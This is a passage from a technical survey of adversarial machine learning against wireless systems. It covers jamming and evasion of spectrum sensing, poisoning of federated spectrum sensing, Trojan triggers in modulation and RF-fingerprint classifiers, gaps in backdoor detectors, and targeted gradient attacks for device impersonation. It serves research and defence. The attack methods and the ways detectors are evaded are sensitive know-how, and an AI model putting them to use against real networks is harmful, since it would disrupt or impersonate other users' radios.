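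The companion study also shows how jamming can become a causative attack. The radio in that study could label new training samples by whether it received an ACK, marking the slot as idle if it did and busy if it didn't. Jamming the data transmission removes the ACK and so corrupts the label, whereas transmitting during sensing corrupts the reading. Corrupting the labels also reduced throughput to about 46%.

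### How much is due to the neural network?

Sagduyu and colleagues present the evasion attack as an attack on machine learning, but the positions and powers in the simulation suggest that it would also have fooled a much simpler detector. The attacker's signal travels along the diagonal and reaches the radio at 5 times the noise. This raises the average reading of an idle channel from 1 to 6, compared with 11 for a busy channel. A detector that compares the current reading with a fixed threshold of, say, 4 would also usually classify the attacked channel as busy.

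A signal at 5 times the noise has a PNR of 7 dB, well above the 0 dB that Sadeghi and Larsson set as the limit for a nearly imperceptible perturbation. The attacker also doesn't shape the signal to exploit the network. It uses the surrogate to decide when to transmit, and would send the same signal against any detector. In a sense, the radio correctly detects a transmission during the sensing period, but it wrongly treats the channel as occupied for the rest of the slot.

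Similar attacks existed before neural networks were used for spectrum sensing. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes primary user emulation, in which an attacker imitates the licensed user of a band so that other radios stay off the band. The attacker may want to use the band or only to keep others off it. In *Securing Cognitive Radio Networks against Primary User Emulation Attacks* (2013), Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed checking where a signal comes from as well as how strong it is. Such a location check might also expose the attacker in the 2019 simulation, whatever classifier the radio used.

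Timing explains most of the rest. If the attacker sent its 99 signals in randomly chosen slots, it would hit about a fifth of the idle ones, and throughput would fall only to about 79%, assuming each signal affects only its own slot. If it transmitted in every sensing period, it could silence the radio almost completely without a surrogate, but it would use about five times the energy. The surrogate therefore saves energy and makes the attacker less conspicuous.

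Erpek and colleagues measured how much timing matters in data jamming. Without a jammer, the radio delivered 0.766 packets per slot. A jammer that jammed a random half of the slots reduced this to 0.383, one that transmitted whenever the current power exceeded the best fixed threshold reduced it to 0.140, and one with a surrogate reduced it to 0.050. But the random jammer also transmitted less often than the one with the surrogate, which the error counts imply was active in 384 of 500 slots. A random jammer that active would have left about 0.18 packets per slot. Learned timing was still clearly better, but by less than the published comparison with random jamming suggests.

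The network's use of past readings could have added to the damage, because each false reading stays among its inputs for ten slots and might spoil decisions in slots the attacker did not target. The results show little sign of this. The radio still succeeded in 3 idle slots, close to the 4 successes that the surrogate missed in its own test. Running the same attack against a threshold detector would settle the question, but Sagduyu and colleagues did not report this test.

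An attack in the companion study relies even less on the classifier. The radio must stay silent for two slots after it detects a high-priority user, and the attacker imitates that user. Sagduyu and colleagues found that this attack reduced throughput from 79.62% to 11.92%. It also required 46.20% fewer transmissions than the ordinary attack on sensing, because of the rule about staying silent.

### Defence by deliberate wrong decisions

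The evasion and causative attacks both depend on the surrogate, so Sagduyu and colleagues tried to corrupt its training data. The radio sometimes does the opposite of what its classifier recommends, transmitting in a slot labelled busy or staying silent in one labelled idle. This changes which slots end with an ACK and gives the attacker misleading labels. By the decision rule, this defence is a causative attack on the attacker's model.

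The radio chooses slots in which its classifier is most confident, with a score far from the boundary between idle and busy. Those slots show the clearest patterns, so a wrong label there misleads the surrogate most.

The table gives the results under the evasion attack. The number of transmissions follows from the published throughput and success ratio. For example, a throughput of 76.04% means 73 successes in 96 idle slots, and a success ratio of 18.07% means those 73 successes came from 404 transmissions.

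| Wrong decisions allowed | Successes missed by the surrogate | Throughput | Success ratio | Transmissions in 500 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.21% | 3.13% | 75.00% | 4 |
| 10% | 10.59% | 15.63% | 15.31% | 98 |
| 20% | 35.29% | 41.67% | 28.78% | 139 |
| 40% | 42.67% | 51.04% | 18.22% | 269 |
| 60% | 69.44% | 76.04% | 18.07% | 404 |
| 80% | 93.22% | 56.25% | 13.30% | 406 |

(The paper labels the second column as false alarms. Its text, however, gives 4.21% as the share of successes that the surrogate missed, and the throughput rises with this column up to the 60% level, as it should if these are missed successes.)

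At the defence's best setting, throughput recovers to 76.04%, but only 18.07% of transmissions succeed. Only 96 slots were idle, so at least 308 of the 404 transmissions took place while the background transmitter was active. A radio that ignored its sensor and transmitted in all 500 slots would succeed about 95 times, giving a throughput of about 99% and a success ratio of 19%, and an attack on sensing wouldn't affect it. Sensing is meant to keep the radio from disturbing other users. At this setting the defence largely gives up that protection, which would be unacceptable in a band where radar has priority.

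Sagduyu and colleagues suggest a variant that causes less interference. The receiver misleads the attacker instead, by withholding some ACKs and sending others when no packet has arrived. The radio sends the receiver a one-bit flag to signal when to do this. They expected similar protection but gave no separate results for this variant.

The radio doesn't need to know whether an attacker is present. It can try several levels of wrong decisions and keep the one that gives the highest throughput. When nobody is attacking, the best level is zero. In the companion study, Sagduyu and colleagues treated this search as a game in which the radio moves first and the attacker then trains the best surrogate it can. Against the attacker who imitated a high-priority user, the radio settled on a level of 22%, which raised throughput from 11.92% to 32.31%, still far below the 79.62% without an attack.

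This defence doesn't work against an attacker who doesn't use a surrogate. Erpek and colleagues found that it raised throughput from 0.050 to 0.216 packets per slot against the learning jammer but couldn't mitigate random or threshold-based jamming. In the 2019 simulation, the equivalent attacker would transmit in every sensing period.

Other systems can mislead an observer with less loss of performance. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) considers an adversary who tries to infer a radar's strategy from its behaviour, and finds that small deliberate deviations from the best strategy are enough to confuse the adversary considerably. A radio can also change channels, which was not possible in the single-channel simulation. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), a radio learns by trial and error which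 channel, power and modulation to use while the jammer changes its own tactics. The radio sustained high data rates without knowing the jammer's strategy in advance.

### Exploratory attacks since 2025

Newer exploratory attacks extract other information, often from signals that a radio can't easily falsify. Two of them involve federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and exchange only updates to its parameters. Encryption hides the content of the updates but not their size or timing. An update takes about four bytes per parameter, so a model with a million parameters produces bursts of about 4 megabytes, separated by pauses while the device trains.

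Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, used such patterns in Wi-Fi traffic to tell whether a device was training a convolutional network (common for images) or a recurrent network (common for sequences). Their attacker observed traffic at the access point for 250 to 300 seconds. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, exceeded 98% when every device trained one of the two kinds, and was up to 91% when other traffic was mixed in. They assumed each device kept a fixed hardware address, although many devices can randomise theirs.

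An outsider can't see packets in a 5G network, but the base station's scheduling messages are unencrypted and show how much data each device may send and when. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) used these messages on a test network with three devices to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with an average F1 score of 0.930. They describe the attacker as passive, but it first tries to connect to the network, which makes the base station reveal part of its configuration. The attack is still exploratory under the rule because it changes neither the model's inputs nor its training data, but a defender who assumes the attacker never transmits would have the wrong threat model.

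Both attacks reveal only the model's family, which is much less than a surrogate provides. An attacker inside the network can learn more. In the Open RAN setting that Gajjar and colleagues studied, a malicious application can read the same measurements as the victim's application and see the decisions the victim's application makes. It can therefore train a surrogate on the victim's own inputs and labels, which the attacker in the 2019 simulation couldn't obtain.

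*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes an attack that hides the model's parameters in the victim device's wireless transmissions. When the SNR was high, the stolen copy was as accurate as the original. The attacker needs more than a receiver, because something inside the device has to put the parameters into the signal.

Ma and colleagues note that an outsider could train a surrogate on recorded transmissions from the victim's devices. They add that collecting these recordings would take a very long time and might yield poor data, because the outsider controls neither how often the devices transmit nor the SNR.

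## Attacks on training: corrupted data and hidden triggers

A radio's training data can come from its own antenna, other sensors, devices that train a shared model or an outside supplier, and an attacker can corrupt any of these sources. Anyone in range can send signals to the antenna, but the other routes require control of a sensor, a participating device or something the supplier delivers. Ordinary poisoning makes a model less accurate in general, whereas a Trojan attack leaves its usual accuracy almost unchanged and adds an error that the attacker can trigger later.

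### How false samples move a threshold

A simple detector might label a slot busy if the measured power exceeds a threshold. In training, it sets the threshold midway between the mean power of slots labelled idle and the mean power of those labelled busy. If these means are 1 and 9, the threshold is 5.

Suppose an attacker transmits in a fifth of the idle slots, raising those readings to 9 while the labels stay "idle". The idle mean becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, and the threshold becomes (2.6 + 9) / 2 = 5.8. The detector now labels busy slots with readings between 5 and 5.8 as idle, so the radio transmits over whoever is using the channel. If busy readings are spread evenly from 4 to 14, the detector misses 18% of busy slots, up from 10%.

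An attacker who can change the labels could cause the same shift without transmitting, by relabelling busy slots as idle until they make up a fifth of the idle set.

Using medians instead of means would make the detector harder to mislead. With a fifth of the idle samples corrupted, 62.5% of the clean idle readings fall below the idle median, which is probably still close to 1. But once corrupted samples outnumber clean ones, the median is a corrupted reading.

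In the 2019 simulation, transmitting during retraining had a similar effect on a neural network, which afterwards mistook far more busy slots for idle ones. The attacker has to know when the radio is collecting samples. If the radio retrains at regular intervals, an attacker could work out the timing using a method that Sagduyu and colleagues explain in their companion study. The accuracy of the radio's decisions changes when the new model takes over, which marks the end of the retraining period. The attacker can then vary the length of its attack to work out how long the period lasts.

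The attacker also has to corrupt enough samples. When the attacker in the companion study imitated a high-priority user during retraining, throughput fell only from 79.62% to 74.23%. Sagduyu and colleagues attribute this small drop to how few transmissions the imitation involves.

### False reports from sensors

Several radios can sense a channel together and send their readings to a fusion centre, a server that makes one decision for all of them. In spectrum sensing data falsification, a dishonest sensor sends the centre a false reading, so it doesn't have to transmit on the channel. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* distinguishes malicious sensors, which try to confuse the fusion centre, from greedy ones, which always report that a band is occupied. Faulty sensors can also send wrong reports without an attacker.

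In their 2020 article on wireless security, Sagduyu and colleagues classify false reports as poisoning. Under the rule for identifying attack types, however, the type depends on how the fusion centre uses the report. The attack is evasion if the centre only feeds the report to a trained model, and causative if it also trains on the report.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, studied a case that is mostly evasion. They recorded TV channels for 100 hours with 20 receivers inside and outside a building. The fusion centre trained on the first five hours, before the attack began. With eight dishonest sensors, it made wrong decisions in 45% to 80% of time slots, depending on which of eight defences it used. Three dishonest sensors caused wrong decisions in about 19% of slots on average. Location also mattered. One group of five outdoor sensors caused wrong decisions in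 43% of slots, while one group of five indoor sensors did so in 17%.

One of the eight defences gives each sensor a trust score based on its past reports. This exposes the fusion centre to a causative attack, because a dishonest sensor can report accurately until it has gained influence and then send false reports. The trust-based defence nevertheless had the lowest error rate of all the defences when eight sensors were dishonest. Luo and colleagues proposed an additional rule that limits how often any group of sensors can reverse the decision. This rule reduced the share of disrupted slots by 78% on average.

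### Dishonest participants in federated learning

In federated learning, a server usually averages the model parameters that the devices send back. The server never receives the devices' data, so it can't check the labels. A malicious device can train on false labels and send the server the resulting parameters.

Many defences replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values. These defences assume an honest majority. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail even when most radios in the network are honest. In its experiments, 30% of the radios were malicious, and the server picked a random 10% of all radios for each training round. Sometimes most of the radios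 picked were malicious, which made both defences fail and accuracy fall substantially.

Such rounds are rare but hard to avoid. If 30 of 100 radios are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least six of the ten are malicious in about 4% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 98%.

Pham and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't need an honest majority. The server simulates attacks on a small trusted dataset and discards any incoming update that resembles the results. This works only if the server guesses the kind of attack reasonably well. They note that performance may vary if, for example, the real attack targets a different channel from the simulated one.

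Their system may have another weakness outside their threat model. The radios label their own samples with the current model, then correct some labels by changing the highest-power "idle" samples to "busy". An outsider who transmits in idle slots might therefore corrupt the labels without controlling any of the radios.

Honest devices can also differ so much that a filter rejects them as attackers. In *Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks*, Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) simulated 11 receivers, each with about half its samples from one main modulation scheme. Two attackers relabelled their main schemes, GFSK and QPSK, as CPFSK. A defence called multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, did worse than no defence, even though it was given the number of attackers. It sometimes excluded honest receivers, so the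 model lost their correct data.

Zhang and colleagues instead weighted each update by its similarity to the other updates and to the previous shared model. Accuracy under attack stayed almost as high as without one. But they tested at most two attackers, who did nothing to make their updates look normal. They also describe their data as real, although its 11 modulation schemes and 99,000 samples match the simulated dataset RML2016.10a.

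### How a Trojan attack works

The detector in the worked example has only one threshold, so corrupting it affects every slot with a reading near that level. A neural network has enough parameters to learn an exception while its other decisions stay the same. A Trojan attack makes use of this:

1. The attacker chooses a target label.
2. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small phase shift, to some training samples from other classes.
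3. The attacker changes the labels of those samples to the target label.
4. The victim trains the network, which learns to recognise the normal classes and also to associate the trigger with the target label.
5. During operation, the attacker sends a signal that contains the trigger, and the network gives it the target label.

Until the last step, the network behaves normally. An engineer who tests it on clean signals has no reason to suspect anything.

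### The phase-shift trigger of 2019

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, introduced this kind of attack on wireless signal classifiers. They considered a system that admits only signals with one permitted modulation scheme. An attacker could get in by making the classifier mistake another scheme for the permitted one.

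Their trigger rotates every I/Q sample in a window by the same angle. Rotating a sample with I = 1 and Q = 1 by 15 degrees, for example, gives I = 0.71 and Q = 1.22. The amplitude remains √2, so a power measurement wouldn't reveal the trigger.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used 16QAM and 8PSK signals from the RML2016.10a dataset. They rotated some of the 16QAM samples as a trigger and labelled them 8PSK. With 100 poisoned samples, which they count as 10% of the total, the classifier labelled over 90% of triggered 16QAM signals as 8PSK at every SNR. Even with 400 poisoned samples, its accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an uncorrupted classifier. However, with only two classes, a classifier that was guessing would choose 8PSK about half the time, so the success rate at very low SNR partly reflects noise.

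The attacker doesn't need to know the channel gain, because the channel rotates clean and triggered signals by the same angle, so the difference between them remains. But the classifier can recognise the extra rotation only if clean signals tend to arrive with a consistent phase. That seems to have been true of this dataset. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried rotating the training samples at random as a defence, accuracy on clean signals at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals. The attack may therefore work less well on a receiver whose signals arrive with unpredictable phases.

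### A trigger made by the transmitter's amplifier

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu added their trigger to recorded samples, which requires access to the dataset. Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, created the trigger in the transmitter instead, before anyone records the signal.

A power amplifier can't produce more than a certain amplitude, so it clips anything above that limit. The attacker looks for samples within 10% of the limit and raises them just past it. If the limit is 1, the attacker raises a sample of 0.95 to just above 1, so that the amplifier clips it, and leaves a sample of 0.80 alone. The resulting distortion spreads through the signal and serves as the trigger. Because amplifiers also distort clean signals, the trigger is hard to tell from normal distortion.

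Salmi and Bogucka simulated 10,000 symbols of OFDM, a method that divides data among many narrow frequencies, with 11 modulation schemes and a fading channel. With 5% of the symbols poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at an SNR of 8 dB and over 92% from −8 to 10 dB. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of the uncorrupted model's. In the same simulation, the 2019 phase shift needed 12% poisoned to reach 95% success.

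Although the attack is called physical, the attacker still has to alter the dataset by changing the labels of the poisoned samples. The scenario would be more realistic if transmitters reported their own modulation schemes during data collection, since a dishonest transmitter could then supply both the signal and the false label.

Activating the trigger is also harder in practice than in Salmi and Bogucka's simulation, which adds the trigger directly to the received signal. The attacker estimates the amplifier's distortion and transmits it on top of someone else's signal. The trigger therefore reaches the receiver through the attacker's own channel, which can change its strength and phase. Salmi and Bogucka assume that the channel doesn't affect the trigger and cite the 2019 result, but that result concerns a rotation of the whole signal.

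Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, place a different trigger in the part of the signal that most influences the classifier's decision. It succeeded 68.7% of the time at −16 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB. A trigger of noise at random positions succeeded only 22.7% of the time at −16 dB. Their poisoning ratio of about 4% is the share of each signal that the trigger covers, so it isn't comparable with the 5% of training symbols in their amplifier study.

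### Triggers in downloaded models

A victim can also acquire a Trojan even if its own data is clean. Engineers often download a pre-trained model, which turns signals into features, and train a small classifier on top of it. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who takes a clean pre-trained model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version.

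The attacker doesn't know which devices the victim will want to identify, so there are no labels to change. Instead, the attacker retrains the model to produce a fixed, unusual set of features for each of eight noise patterns. Whatever classifier the victim adds will probably misclassify those features.

Zhao and colleagues tested nine pre-trained models on five sets of Wi-Fi and LoRa recordings, covering 10 to 130 devices each. The attacker put triggers in 10% of the retraining samples. Accuracy on clean signals mostly fell by less than one percentage point, and at most by about five. Half of the corrupted models did at least as well as the clean ones. When a signal contained a trigger, the classifier named the wrong device in 73% to 99% of cases. Some of the corrupted models also misidentified over 40% of clean signals, so the trigger did not cause all of these errors. Zhao and colleagues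 added the triggers to recordings rather than transmitting them.

### Where detection methods fail

Most methods for finding Trojans come from image classification. They look for signs of a trigger in the network's behaviour or its activations, the values that its neurons produce for a given input:

- An outlier test flags activations that lie far from the median.
- Activation clustering checks whether the activations fall into separate clean and poisoned groups.
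- Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to any input. An unusually small change suggests a trigger.
- STRIP mixes an input with other signals. If the label hardly ever changes, the input probably contains a trigger.

The outlier test and Neural Cleanse both use an anomaly index, which is a value's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. An index above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose the smallest changes for five labels have sizes 9, 10, 10, 11 and 4. The median is 10 and the median distance from it is 1, so the label with size 4 has an index of 6 / 1.4826, or about 4.

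| Method | Trigger | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier test | phase shift | misses 48 poisoned samples per label; the difference grows at 480 | Davaslioglu and Sagduyu |
| Clustering with a trained classifier | phase shift | over 98% accuracy with 80 poisoned samples | Davaslioglu and Sagduyu |
| Activation clustering | amplifier distortion | no clear separation | Salmi and Bogucka |
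| Activation clustering | orthogonal random vectors | detects 72.2% | Salmi and Bogucka |
| Activation clustering | noise at random positions | detects 29.3% | Salmi and Bogucka |
| Neural Cleanse | amplifier distortion | index 0.92 to 1.13, missed | Salmi and Bogucka |
| Neural Cleanse | orthogonal random vectors | index 2.6, caught | Salmi and Bogucka |
| STRIP | amplifier distortion | under 54% confidence, missed | Salmi and Bogucka |
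| STRIP | orthogonal random vectors | 95% confidence, caught | Salmi and Bogucka |
| STRIP | noise patterns in pre-trained models | little difference in most cases | Zhao and colleagues |

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu got the best result in the table, over 98%, by reducing the activations to two or three dimensions and training a classifier to separate clean samples from poisoned ones. This result is also the least useful in practice, because the training requires known examples of both, which a defender who doesn't yet know the trigger wouldn't have. Activation clustering needs no such examples, but it failed against the amplifier trigger.

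Each method depends on an assumption about the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that can be added to any signal, but the effect of clipping depends on the signal itself. STRIP works only if the trigger still dominates after the signal is mixed with others. In the amplifier study, the average entropy of the labels after mixing, a measure of their variety, was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, so STRIP could hardly distinguish them.

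Salmi and Bogucka also report that the trigger guided by the classifier's sensitivity went undetected by all three of the newer methods. But its results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are identical to those for the amplifier trigger, even though the triggers and simulations were different, so the two sets of results may not be independent measurements.

### Why a Trojan attack belongs to both training and operation

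Neither the corrupted training nor the later trigger has much effect alone. When Zhao and colleagues added their triggers to signals sent to uncorrupted models, accuracy fell by 0.02% to 5.75%. The corrupted models worked almost normally on signals without a trigger. A Trojan attack therefore combines a causative attack, in which the attacker plants the trigger during training, with an evasion attack, in which the attacker uses it.

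This gives a defender two chances to stop the attack, by finding the corruption before deployment or by rejecting triggered signals afterwards. The attacker also needs access at two times, which may be far apart. A supplier could plant the trigger, and someone else who knows it could transmit it months later.

The damage from ordinary poisoning continues after the attacker stops transmitting, but a test on trustworthy clean data can reveal it. In the worked example, such a test would show the detector missing 18% of busy slots instead of 10%. The same test can miss a Trojan completely because clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

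Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a Trojan either. Zhao and colleagues retrained part of each corrupted model on clean signals, and the attack remained effective in most cases. Even with 60% of the parameters retrained, the success rate fell only slightly, and only for one of the models. In federated learning, attackers can also design a backdoor to stay effective after they stop taking part in training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes one called Chameleon, although this evidence doesn't come from radio classifiers.

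## State the goal: any error or one chosen error

A non-targeted attack on a trained classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the correct one, y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the wrong label the attacker chose, y′. Any attack that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the non-targeted one, so the best targeted attack can never be easier than the best non-targeted attack.

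*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) lists a third, weaker goal called confidence reduction. The label stays correct but its score falls, for example from 0.85 to 0.50, so noise can more easily cause an error.

### Two optimisation problems

An attacker can search for either error with the loss function used in training. Write L(x, y) for the loss on input x when y counts as the correct label, and d for the perturbation as it arrives at the receiver. To cause any error, the attacker tries to

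maximize L(x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

To cause a chosen error, the attacker tries to

minimize L(x + d, y′) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The first problem lowers the score of the true class without specifying which class replaces it. The second raises the score of y′ relative to all the others.

The limit ε keeps the perturbation small, but the attacker must choose how to measure its size. The L2 norm, ‖d‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the perturbation's I and Q values. Its square is the perturbation's energy, and dividing that energy by the number of samples gives the average power P_d. For a given signal, limiting the L2 norm therefore also limits the PSR. Adesina and colleagues call the L2 norm the natural choice in wireless for this reason, and Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, describe it as the most common one.

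A limit on the largest change to any single value, which is common in image research, differs from a limit on power. Adding 0.1 to every I value in a window of 128 samples takes the same energy as adding 1.13 to one of them, so a power limit that allows one change also allows the other. But the largest single change is about 11 times as big in the second case.

### The gradient methods

A neural network is too complicated to solve exactly, so attackers rely on the gradient of its loss, ∇L. For a window of 128 samples, ∇L is a list of 256 numbers, one for each I and Q value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding value increases.

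The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step in the direction of the gradient, scaled to length ε:

d = ε ∇L(x, y) / ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each number, so it changes every value by the same amount:

d = ε sign(∇L(x, y))

To cause a chosen error, the attacker calculates the gradient with y′ in place of y and steps in the opposite direction. For FGM, this gives d = −ε ∇L(x, y′) / ‖∇L(x, y′)‖₂.

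FGSM can waste power on values that barely affect the loss. Suppose only 64 of the 256 values noticeably affect it, all equally. FGM puts nearly all its energy into those 64, while FGSM spreads its energy evenly over all 256, so FGSM needs four times the power, or 6 dB more, to raise the loss by the same amount. The FGSM perturbation can also be conspicuous. In a BPSK example that Flowers and colleagues plotted, the I values carried the signal, which partly hid the perturbation, but in the Q values it stood out as a box-shaped wave.

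Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If the total perturbation exceeds the limit, the attacker scales it back. With an L2 limit of 3, for example, the attacker multiplies a perturbation of length 4 by 0.75.

An attack that takes repeated steps can need much less power. *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems* (DelVecchio, 2020) summarises an experiment by Bair and co-authors (2019) with an iterative version of FGSM in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. At PSRs from −15 to 0 dB, this version lowered a modulation classifier's accuracy about as much as FGSM did with 10 dB more power.

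Owfi and colleagues explain that the Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the error, instead of the largest effect within a fixed limit.

### The distance to each wrong label

A simple calculation shows why a chosen error can cost so much more. Write s_k(x) for the network's raw score for class k, before the network rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The true class y leads class k by the gap

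G_k = s_y(x) − s_k(x)

For a small perturbation, each score changes almost linearly:

s_k(x + d) ≈ s_k(x) + ∇s_k · d

The perturbation therefore reduces the gap by (∇s_k − ∇s_y) · d, and class k overtakes the true class once this exceeds G_k. For a perturbation of fixed length, the reduction is largest when d points in the same direction as ∇s_k − ∇s_y, and it then equals ‖∇s_k − ∇s_y‖₂ times the length of d. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length

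ρ_k = G_k / ‖∇s_k − ∇s_y‖₂

This is the distance to class k. An attacker who wants any error only has to move the input by the smallest of these distances, while one who wants the class y′ has to move it by at least the distance to y′.

In an invented example, a 16QAM signal has ‖∇s_k − ∇s_y‖₂ equal to 2 for every wrong class. The window has 128 samples with an average power of 1.

| Wrong label | Score gap | Distance | PSR needed | Extra power over 64QAM |
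|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64QAM | 0.6 | 0.3 | −31.5 dB | none |
| QPSK | 2.4 | 1.2 | −19.5 dB | 12 dB |
| BPSK | 4 | 2 | −15.1 dB | 16.5 dB |

The required power grows with the square of the distance. QPSK is four times as far away as 64QAM, so reaching it takes 16 times the power, or 12 dB more. For BPSK the factor is (2 / 0.3)², or about 44, which is 16.5 dB. An attack at a PSR of −25 dB would cause an error on this signal but could not make the classifier choose QPSK or BPSK.

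The 12 dB is a minimum, because QPSK's score has to exceed 64QAM's as well as 16QAM's. Moving the signal by 1.2 toward QPSK brings QPSK's score level with 16QAM's. But if the direction toward 64QAM is less than about 75 degrees from the direction toward QPSK, the same movement raises 64QAM's score above both, and the classifier outputs 64QAM.

The easiest error to cause depends on both the gap and the norm of the gradient difference, which varies from class to class in a real network. If the norm were 10 for QPSK instead of 2, the distance to QPSK would be 0.24, and QPSK would be closer than 64QAM despite its larger gap.

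Raising the loss on the true class tends to cause a nearby error without the attacker choosing it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the differences ∇s_k − ∇s_y over the wrong classes k, each weighted by that class's rescaled score. In the example, 64QAM gets 83% of the total weight, QPSK 14% and BPSK 3%.

### Measured attacks on modulation classifiers

Flowers and colleagues attacked a network trained on RML2016.10a by adding FGSM perturbations directly to its input. They report the perturbation's power as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the PSR with its sign reversed. At a PSR of −10 dB, accuracy fell below random guessing, which is about 9% with 11 classes. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to lower accuracy by the same amount.

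They also measured the smallest score gap for single signals as the power increased. The label is wrong once this gap becomes negative, which happened at a PSR of about −30 dB for a 16QAM signal and about −15 dB for a BPSK signal. The wrong labels for the BPSK signal stayed within the family of schemes that vary amplitude and phase. At the highest power, the network labelled the 16QAM signal as 64QAM, but only narrowly. A single long step can overshoot because the gradient at the starting point describes only the area nearby.

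These examples fit the idea that some errors are much closer than others, although they cover only one signal per scheme. Flowers and colleagues concluded that how hard a targeted attack is depends on both the true scheme and the chosen one.

According to DelVecchio, Bair and co-authors tested targeted attacks by trying to make a classifier mistake QPSK and AM-DSB, an analogue scheme, for each of ten other schemes. For most of these targets, the classifier's score for the chosen label didn't reach 50% until the PSR was around 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the signal. Requiring a 50% score is stricter than requiring the chosen label to score highest, since one of 11 labels can score highest with much less than 50%.

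Even so, 0 dB is a lot of power. An attacker could cancel the original signal and send a genuine signal of the chosen scheme in its place, which would get the same label without exploiting the network. If the two signals are unrelated and equally strong, this takes twice the original signal's power (a PSR of 3 dB), so a perturbation at 0 dB only halves the power needed.

### Impersonating a device

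When a network authenticates devices by their fingerprints, a sensor may lose access if the classifier mistakes it for any other device. An attacker who can choose the label can pass as a particular device, such as the one with the most privileges.

Ma and colleagues compared both goals on the same network, a convolutional classifier for ten LoRa transmitters. They used PGD with full knowledge of the model. At a PSR of −30 dB, the non-targeted attack reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, with wrong labels spread over all the devices. They then chose one device, D7, as the target:

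| PSR | Packets labelled D7 | Estimated share of other devices' packets labelled D7 |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 21.3% | 13% |
| −25 dB | 71.6% | 68% |
| −5 dB | 98.9% | 99% |

The last column corrects for the way Ma and colleagues calculate success. Their formula counts every packet labelled D7, including those D7 sent. If each device sent a tenth of the packets and the classifier recognised all of D7's, an attack that did nothing would score 10%.

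The non-targeted attack succeeded on about 95% of packets at −30 dB. The targeted attack reached that rate somewhere between −25 and −5 dB, so it needed 5 to 25 dB more power. The 12 and 16.5 dB in the invented example fall within this range, but the range is too wide to test the linear model. Ma and colleagues also report a non-targeted success rate of 96.2% at −54 dB, which is hard to reconcile with 95% at −30 dB, since they found that success rises with power.

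At −5 dB, Ma and colleagues made each device the target in turn, and the classifier misclassified most of the other devices as the target. For example, when D3 was the target, the convolutional classifier classified 85% of D1's packets as D3's. All the packets came from the ten enrolled devices, so the experiment shows one enrolled device passing for another. An outsider's transmitter might need more or less power.

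### Misleading an eavesdropper while the partner decodes

A receiver can still recover the data from a signal that a classifier has mislabeled. *Targeted adversarial examples against RF deep classifiers*, by Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Morman (2019), describes a targeted attack on a classifier that distinguishes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee signals. The attack fooled the classifier but not a classical demodulator, the part of a receiver that turns the signal back into bits.

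An attacker who wants to disrupt communication would count this as a failure, but a transmitter can use the same effect to hide. It perturbs its signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation, while the intended receiver, which knows the modulation, still decodes the data. Formally, the transmitter is then the attacker and the eavesdropper's classifier is the victim.

This goal requires the eavesdropper to misclassify the signal while the partner's bit error rate (BER), the share of decoded bits that are wrong, stays low. The goal's label covers only the first requirement. The fooling rate also measures only the first, so it could be perfect even if nobody can decode the signal.

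Flowers and colleagues call this case "self protect". They distinguish it from "direct access", where the attacker changes the classifier's input, and from "cover", where a separate transmitter sends the perturbation. In the self-protect case, the perturbation stays synchronized with the signal but also reaches the partner.

In simulations with FGSM and no error correction, they found that the cost depended strongly on the modulation scheme:

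| Scheme | PSR | Effect on the eavesdropper | Cost to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | correct 20% of the time at an SNR of 10 dB, almost never at high SNR | about 2 dB more transmit power for the same BER |
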